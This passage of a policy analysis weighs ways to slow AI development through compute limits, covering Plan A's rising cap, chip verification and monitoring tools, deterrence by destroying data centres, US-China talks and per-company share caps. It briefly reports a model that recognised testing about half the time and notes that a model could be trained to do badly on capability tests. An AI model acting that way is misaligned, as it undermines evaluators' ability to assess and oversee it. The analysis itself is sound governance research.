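A company that broke the limit and went back to 66 per cent could progress about 2.8 times as fast as rivals that complied, though it would lose sales by taking chips away from customers. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if a company holds back while others don't, a rival could release a better model any week and win over customers, investors and researchers. She notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk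 system without similar safeguards. If a voluntary compute limit had a similar clause, one company breaking the limit could free all the others from it.

Companies that agreed on a limit among themselves would also face antitrust risk, as they would with any joint slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American law's antitrust exemption for some joint research gives only partial protection. A limit set by law would avoid this problem.

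A limit on American companies' compute wouldn't bind China, and a year's delay is longer than the American lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. ChinaTalk nevertheless expects such a limit to erase only part of the lead, because slower American progress would leave Chinese labs less to copy. Chinese labs save time through distillation and by copying methods that American labs have shown to work, and without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The argument is weaker if Chinese labs can make the same discoveries themselves once nobody is ahead of them.

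Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to put either the MIRI treaty or Plan A in place.

### A ceiling that rises

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development in the late 2020s, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the scenario, the two governments would tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers. They would also track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips.

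Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train and sell models in these data centres. The two countries would raise the limit on capabilities together and by the same amount, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. Progress would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were roughly as capable as the most brilliant people. Researchers would keep systems of that level in secure facilities and use them to work on alignment before anyone built more capable ones.

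Plan A differs most from the MIRI treaty in its timescale. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long alignment will take to solve. Astral Codex Ten argues that a long halt becomes dangerous. Agreements collapse, as the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia did in the 2020s. Better algorithms and chips would make secret projects easier. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips could eventually gain a decisive advantage, though AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. The two countries in Plan A should therefore get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

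A rising cap on compute creates a different problem, because the more compute there is when an agreement collapses, the faster an intelligence explosion could be. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under Plan A, and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

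This makes leaving the agreement much more attractive, because a country that broke away first could turn a small head start into a huge lead, and its rivals would have very little time to notice and respond. The two governments could reduce the danger by also limiting the growth of compute, but Plan A relies on that growth to make the agreement popular. In the scenario, each citizen gets a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as compute production expands.

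One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that governments would leave AI companies in private hands once they believed superintelligence was so dangerous. That worry seems reasonable, and a government takeover would bring back the risks of a single national project.

Unlike a cap on compute, a cap on what a model can do doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. That may be one reason OpenAI's leaders also favour such a limit. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But capability is harder to measure than compute. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests, though AI Futures Project thinks auditors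 could probably catch this.

### Choosing the wrong limit

Any of these limits would delay useful inventions as well as dangerous ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists faster economic growth and new cures for diseases among the benefits a slowdown could postpone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. They would prepare a limit now but apply it only once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move compute and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

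A conditional limit does little harm if the danger never comes, but it works only if somebody recognises the threshold in time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they chose a threshold below the scale of existing models. That threshold could turn out to be far too strict, and patients would then wait years for treatments that a harmless model might have helped to find.

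How much people should be willing to give up also depends on whether an intelligence explosion is near, and experts disagree about that. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes more resources than the last. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Outsiders can't check much of that data, so the guess doesn't settle the dispute.

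AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, a far longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. If Naam is right that AI isn't speeding up research much, companies would lose little by using an older model. If it is, the rule would slow them most when progress was fastest. A cap set at a fixed percentage of compute would instead gain most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. People would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

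*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly objects that a complete pause may use up people's patience before AI reaches the levels that most need study. It recommends several limits on research compute that change as AI advances, and a tax on deploying the most capable models.

If companies keep buying chips during a ban on large training runs, they can do a much larger run as soon as the ban expires. A company limited to 10²⁵ operations, for example, might by then have enough chips for 10²⁷. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* observes that developers learn from the runs in between, so a company that skipped them might not get the full benefit of the hundredfold increase. AI Impacts still recommends raising a limit gradually, or replacing it with safety checks on each training run, rather than letting it lapse.

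Governments could limit risk directly instead of choosing a level of compute. AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the law cap it at around 1 per cent a month. That is very high, since if three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40 per cent in 17 months. The group considers even this cap hard to achieve, because AI would change so rapidly during an intelligence explosion. A risk limit would reward companies for choosing safer methods, which a compute limit doesn't do. But it would depend on the assessors' judgement, and a government that wanted to punish a company could press them to find its models too dangerous.

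## Checking a compute agreement and dealing with cheating

A government that accepts a limit on compute needs to know that its rivals are keeping to it too. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs. Each would declare its chips, let the other confirm the count, and accept some monitoring of what the chips do. If one side caught the other cheating, it would have to respond before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

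*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools for this kind of work by how close they are to being usable. Some already exist as products or working prototypes. Others need engineering but no new science, and the rest either need years of research or are only ideas. The table groups the main ones by the step where they would help.

| Step | Ready now | Needs engineering | Needs research, or only an idea |
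|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the chips | Customs and trade data | A registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction | Chip identities based on tiny physical differences |
| Confirm the count | Site inspections, electricity readings | Software that checks where a chip is | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Monitor their use | Cloud billing records, software that recognises training at cooperative sites | Software that recognises training when the operator disguises it | Meters inside the chip |
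| Detect a breach | Surprise inspections | Power readings combined with other signals | Cryptographic proof of what a chip trained |
| Respond | Closed cloud accounts, export controls | Limits on the size of clusters | Off-switches inside the chip, joint approval of large training runs |

### From the declaration to the response

New chips are the easiest to declare. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with fine enough features, so inspectors could start with those factories' sales records. Chips already sold are much harder to trace. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips leave no formal records and that governments may refuse to declare chips in secret military sites.

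Inspectors can confirm a declaration by visiting a data centre and counting its chips. They could also check a chip's location from a distance by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But the method only works on chips that reply. To find undeclared chips, a government would have to look for the electricity they use and the heat they give off. Nobody has published figures on how often other computing is mistaken for AI training in such readings.

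Monitoring how chips are used is harder than counting them. In tests at cooperative sites, software recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. But if one job in 1,000 were forbidden training and the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, inspectors would face about 50 false alarms for every real case. Researchers also haven't systematically tested such software against operators who try to fool it.

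A meter inside each chip would give better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers built those counters for debugging, and the chip's software can access them. One purpose-built design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip and take up less than 1 per cent of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started in January 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in the late 2020s, so the first inspectors would largely have to work without these meters.

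Inspectors could also ask a developer to prove what it had trained. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector would pick a stretch of the training run, repeat it on a cluster that both sides trust, and check whether it produced the same weights. Nobody has yet made this procedure both efficient and provably secure. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were doing forbidden work, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

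Governments can already respond to a breach by closing cloud accounts or stopping chip exports. A stronger measure could be a chip that needs its licence renewed regularly and drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the licence expires. Ansari expects the main objection to be political, because few states would let a rival switch off their computers. Several governments could share that power, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

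Ansari thinks the equipment has to reveal tampering but doesn't have to prevent it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That is enough if the other side then has time to act, which depends on how long the cheater needs to reach a dangerous capability.

### How long a hidden project would take

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors under Plan A would find 98.5 per cent of AI chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But in a world with 20 million H100-equivalents, the hidden 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, enough to repeat a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in about 48 days.

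The breakout time is long because research would go slowly after that. If the group's fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute also holds for much smaller amounts, a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would work about 19 times as slowly as one with all of them.

| What the hidden project has | Time for work that would take a year on all the world's chips |
|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent of the chips | about 19 years |
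| 3 per cent | about 12 years |
| 5 per cent | about 8 years |
| 1.5 per cent, and methods that make each chip worth ten | under 4 years |

These figures are a rough check on the group's estimate. They assume that the hidden stock never grows, that the chips keep working, and that a year's work remained when the agreement began. If only six months' work remained, every figure would halve.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for Plan A. Companies would keep researching algorithms and have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A hidden project could read the forbidden methods and use them immediately. Inspectors also can't directly measure how many chips they have missed, so nobody would know which row applied.

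### Dry tinder

A government that left the agreement openly would also have all its declared chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. The tinder stands for the compute that would accumulate under Plan A and make any later intelligence explosion much faster.

Unused algorithms also add to the risk of an intelligence explosion, as does the growing number of countries and companies with enough chips to start one themselves. A government that feared a secret project elsewhere would be tempted to start first, because the winner could have superintelligence within a week.

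How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments freeze chip production and let algorithms improve slowly, though he isn't sure which approach is safer. If the freeze turned out to be a mistake, governments could build more chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. His approach has drawbacks too. A very large model that reasons in readable text may be easier to keep safe than a smaller one that reasons in a form people can't read. A secret project can also copy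 an algorithm far more easily than it can acquire chips.

### Threatening to destroy the chips

AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

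In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance through AI. A state might begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. It would rely on spies, rather than the inspectors used in Plan A, to know when to act.

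Either threat deters a government from cheating only if that government believes its rival would notice the breach in time, be able to destroy the chips, and choose to do so. If these have independent chances of 80, 80 and 50 per cent, the chance of all three is 32 per cent. A government that expected to gain permanent supremacy might accept that risk.

Detecting a breach within days could be too slow for Plan A, because the intelligence explosion might be over by then. The cheater could also copy its model weights elsewhere before its data centres were bombed. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Destroying the chips becomes more complicated when more than two powers have them. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within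 Chinese reach. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the chips within Chinese reach.

Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that an attack would bring retaliation, so neither attacks. Under a compute agreement, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the agreement and China bombed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the economy.

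China would have a further reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would leave it with a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from about half as much. Under Plan A, the United States would hold 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each would also keep some chips in storage that the threat wouldn't affect, and the United States would own 80 per cent of those and China 8 per cent.

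Barnett is more hopeful because he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be worried enough to punish cheating. That is plausible for the leaders who sign the agreement, but Plan A has to last into the 2040s if alignment takes longer than expected, and the signers' successors may not share their worry.

Sabotage without a treaty is an easier choice in one respect, because the attacker doesn't first have to agree to expose its own data centres. But the attacker would be acting on weaker evidence. Spies who found a large data centre might be unable to tell whether it was being used to develop a breakthrough or to answer customers' questions. A cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks, and an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. The threat of sabotage also gives every country a reason to bury and disperse its chips,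 which would make a later agreement harder to check.

Davidson suggests that letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheat's data centres without human approval could make retaliation certain. That would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies. It would also conflict with what the American and Chinese presidents agreed about military AI in November 2026.

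### What happened with nuclear weapons

Inspections and sabotage have both been tried on Iran's nuclear programme. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and could enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. The limits were meant to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2023 American officials put the breakout time at under two weeks.

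In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where it kept more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attack did great damage, but it left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Striking a data centre could have the same effect, and AI models would be harder to account for than uranium because a country can copy them.

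New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks for years. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Inspections never resumed, because Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Barnett is encouraged by the treaty's Soviet-era predecessor, which the two superpowers negotiated despite deep mistrust.

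In both cases, the inspections failed because a government no longer wanted the agreement. Verifying missile limits was also technically easier than verifying compute limits would be. Satellites and inspectors can count the silos and submarines that hold missiles, and newly published research doesn't make existing missiles ten times as powerful. Neither country expected leaving the agreement to give it permanent supremacy within months. A compute agreement would have to withstand at least the same political shocks, and countries would have more to gain by breaking it first.

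### What happened with chips

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. If each chip counted as one H100-equivalent, 140,000 would be 0.7 per cent of the 20 million in our hypothetical world. One year's smuggling could therefore supply almost half the hidden stock that Plan A allows for.

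An agreement would work better than export controls against private smugglers. China has no duty to help enforce American rules, but under a treaty its customs officers and police would be looking for the same chips. Their help would not stop a government that wanted to keep a secret stock.

The American government has also loosened its own controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

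At the same time, the government closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect three days later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump also suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

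These reversals are relevant to the threat to destroy data centres. Forethought notes that Nvidia lobbied successfully against controls that cost it only sales. Companies would fight much harder to stop a government from sacrificing most of the economy.

Still, Ansari cites a judgement that the controls have mostly succeeded in slowing the spread of the most advanced chips. But they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Bessent thinks China is many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will have more factories to watch, including some that the United States and its allies can't pressure.

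### Who would be watched

Any system that tracks chips lets governments see who has them, and an off-switch would let officials shut down people's computing. People who fear concentrated power have good reason to object, because a government could also use a register built to stop superintelligence to find and silence its critics, and a powerful country could use it to coerce a weaker one.

Defenders of tracking reply that it can be narrow. Barnett notes that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors wouldn't need to look at anyone's laptop. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. A cloud company can report how many chip-hours a customer has used without reading the customer's data. Some chips also have a sealed area that can prove certain facts about a job while keeping the model secret. For now this works on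 single chips, but frontier training runs use thousands.

But Barnett's own proposals go beyond data centres. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting from cloud companies. Governments might regularly interview AI researchers about their work, and internet providers might look for traffic that suggested a training run spread across many sites. A university or small company that rents its chips depends on the cloud provider for access, and advocates of distribution want to avoid that dependence.

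Monitoring would also have to cover smaller clusters as algorithms improved. Once somebody had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, it would have to cover much smaller ones, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but a few are enough to run the finished model. The argument that tracking can be narrow is therefore much stronger before such a model exists.

### How long governments can wait

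Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later decided they had to. He rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; a new and more efficient kind of AI; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
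| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread across small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between states |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitors; lobbying by AI companies; states' refusal to admit inspectors; weak deterrence |

Many of these make the others worse. If chips spread to hidden sites, for example, better algorithms become more dangerous because there is more unmonitored hardware to run them on. Training a dangerous model is especially hard to undo, because developers make many copies during ordinary training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

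Barnett gives no deadline. He argues that nobody can say in advance how many scattered chips are too many or which model will be too capable, so governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it and should therefore act early. Because this argument could justify acting at almost any time, it would be weak support for an immediate ban. It better supports the cheaper measures he recommends, such as locating existing chips, putting location checks on new ones and paying for research into monitoring. Governments could also use these measures for milder policies, though policies that rely mainly on lawsuits or company reports would need them less.

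Ansari's timetable supports the same conclusion. Inspectors can follow chips fairly easily while so few factories make them, but Ansari thinks this may last only about as long as it takes to develop and spread the missing hardware. If governments don't start until there is a crisis, they may have to choose between an agreement they can't check well and one that requires them to shut down their data centres so inspectors can see they are off.

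### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would happen by November, while China's State Council said it would happen in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

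Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would check compliance. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Press accounts of the summit describe no formal session of the new dialogue.

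The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and both would need people with technical knowledge at their end of the channel.

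A limit on compute is much further off. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told reporters after the summit that he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly refused to slow American AI down because China might get ahead. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Meanwhile, his ministries protested against the new chip rule.

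Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be near the limit of what relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

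Barnett suggests that rivals begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. The announced terms of the dialogue cover risks, benefits and incidents, and don't mention data centres or chips.

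## Capping any one actor's share of compute

A government that fears concentrated power can cap any one actor's share of the world's compute without capping the total. If no company had more than a tenth of the chips, a company that turned its AI against everyone else could face nine times as much compute as it had, as long as its opponents worked together.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for capping any one actor's share of compute, or defended a particular percentage. Two antimonopoly scholars and the officials who write American export rules have come closest.

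### The nearest ideas

Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania want to govern AI with tools that governments have long used on railways and electricity companies. Their policy brief for Vanderbilt University (2023) describes an industry in which a few companies control each layer. Nvidia had 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI graphics chips, and only TSMC and Samsung could make the smallest and most powerful ones. Under their antimonopoly approach, a government could make a cloud company serve every customer on equal terms, keep it out of businesses that compete with its customers, or build a public cloud as an alternative.

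These tools restrict what an owner does with its chips but leave it free to buy more. A cloud company with half the world's compute could comply by renting it out fairly. That would help a startup that needs chips today, but it would offer little protection if the company were willing to break the law and lock its customers out. A share cap would act earlier, by stopping anyone from owning that much. The AI Now Institute argues that public policy is partly responsible for the scarcity of compute, so governments imposing a cap would be intervening in a market they had helped to shape.

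American export rules have used percentages, but applied them to countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. According to *U.S. Moves to Expand AI Export Restrictions*, close allies would have had to keep 75 per cent of their AI compute within the allied group, while countries such as Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore would have faced a cap. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

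A year later, the Trump administration set its own ratio, letting Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The article warns that this could still mean 2 million sales. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 2 million would be roughly twice the number of H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

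A rule that sets a ratio for new sales can therefore upset the existing balance of compute even when it seems to protect that balance. AI Frontiers estimates that the US has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China. If the same rule covered every kind of chip and both countries bought as much as it allowed, the American lead would gradually shrink towards two to one. The rule has had little effect so far because China has ordered few H200s.

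### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of who owns AI chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, the same number as in our hypothetical world.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25 per cent |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17 per cent |
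| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12 per cent |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11 per cent |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5 per cent |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | 5 per cent |
| Everyone else | nearly 5 million | 24 per cent |

By Epoch AI's count, the five American companies at the top together held 71 per cent of AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), but the three largest owners in the table have 55 per cent.

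The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. Meta uses many of its chips for advertising, and Google uses many of its chips for advertising or cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each frontier developer used in December 2025. The next table compares these estimates with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold and the 16 million that were probably installed and running.

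| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Plausible range | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 9 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 8 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 5 per cent | 6 per cent |
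| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3 per cent | 4 per cent |

A 10 per cent cap on use would barely have affected these developers at the end of 2025, but that could soon change. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share grew by a third. If this continued, its share would rise from 9 per cent to 20 per cent in about three years. In a scenario from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), two leading developers start with 20 per cent between them, grow at the same pace, and reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

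The ownership figures may already be out of date. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, notes that the AI labs are becoming large owners of data centres themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. That equals 40 per cent of the computing power Google owned nine months earlier, though Google isn't the only buyer.

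Ownership is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's research.

China's share depends on what is counted. Its companies officially owned 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled chips and chips that they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would have been 14 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk is confident only that this figure is right to within a factor of ten. Nobody outside China could therefore tell whether a 10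 per cent national cap would leave China room to double its compute or put it well over the limit.

### What a percentage would allow

Suppose an actor owns *C* out of a total of *T*, and the cap is *s*. When it adds *x* new chips, the total grows by *x* as well, so it complies as long as *C + x* is no more than *s(T + x)*. The most it can add is therefore

*x = (sT − C) / (1 − s)*

If total compute is 100 units, an actor that owns 15 can add 6.25 units of new chips under a 20 per cent cap. It then owns 21.25 out of 106.25, which is exactly 20 per cent. If it bought existing chips instead, the total would stay at 100, and it could buy only 5 units.

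An actor that has reached the cap can grow only when others do. Under a 20 per cent cap, it may add one chip for every four that the others together add, and under a 10 per cent cap, one for every nine. The next table applies several caps to the ownership figures for the end of 2025.

| Cap | Companies above it | What they would have to sell | Fewest actors that could own a majority | What an actor at the cap may add for every 100 chips others add |
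|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | about 9.3 million | 11 | 5 |
| 10 per cent | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | about 5.3 million | 6 | 11 |
| 20 per cent | Google | about 1 million | 3 | 25 |
| 25 per cent | None, though Google is at the limit | none | 3 | 33 |

Under a 10 per cent cap, it would take at least six actors to own a majority of all compute. This is much stricter than ordinary competition policy. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated when the sum is above 1,800. The sum for chip ownership at the end of 2025 is roughly 1,250, and a 10 per cent cap would keep it at 1,000 or below. A regulator who thought only about prices might see no need to act, so the case for a cap has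 to rest on concerns about power.

Actors with equal shares of chips can have unequal power because some use their chips more efficiently. An actor with 10 per cent of the chips and three times everyone else's efficiency has 30 units of effective compute against 90 for the rest, or 25 per cent of the total. Three such actors would together have 56 per cent, a majority that the cap was supposed to require six actors to reach. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an actor would have this advantage if its methods were a year ahead.

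Officials could try to correct for efficiency by limiting the actor to about 3.6 per cent of the chips, which would keep its effective share at 10 per cent. But they would need to know how efficient its methods were, information that companies guard closely, and the correction would punish companies for inventing better algorithms.

A share cap also doesn't limit total compute, so the amount each actor is allowed grows with the total. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, an actor at a 10 per cent cap could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half. If the stock grew tenfold, the same run would take three and a half hours. A government that also feared loss of control would need a second rule, such as the 15 per cent limit on research compute.

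### Whose chips count

A cap would give companies a reason to divide their chips among subsidiaries, so an effective one would have to count all chips under common control. Chips in joint ventures are harder to assign to one company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or developers share ownership of some of xAI's data centres and will share ownership of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI assigns such chips to the technology company without applying strict legal criteria, but a law would need a definition that would hold up in court.

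A company could own a fifth of each of five data centres and be the only user of all of them. If each site has a million chips, the company's ownership share amounts to a million chips, but it uses five million. Counting chips in proportion to ownership would therefore let it avoid the cap. A stricter rule could assign every chip in a data centre to any partner with a large stake or the right to decide what runs there.

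Whether a cap applies to owners or users of compute also determines which companies it affects. A 10 per cent cap on ownership would apply to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta but not OpenAI, which rents. A cap on use would apply to OpenAI first. Rivals also rent from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic decides what those chips compute, but xAI's parent company, SpaceX, could cut off its access, so each has part of the power that a cap is meant to limit.

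Even a cap on use needs rules for borderline cases. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent. OpenAI would then have had about 11 per cent of all chips sold by the end of 2025, which would put it over a 10 per cent cap that it would otherwise have met.

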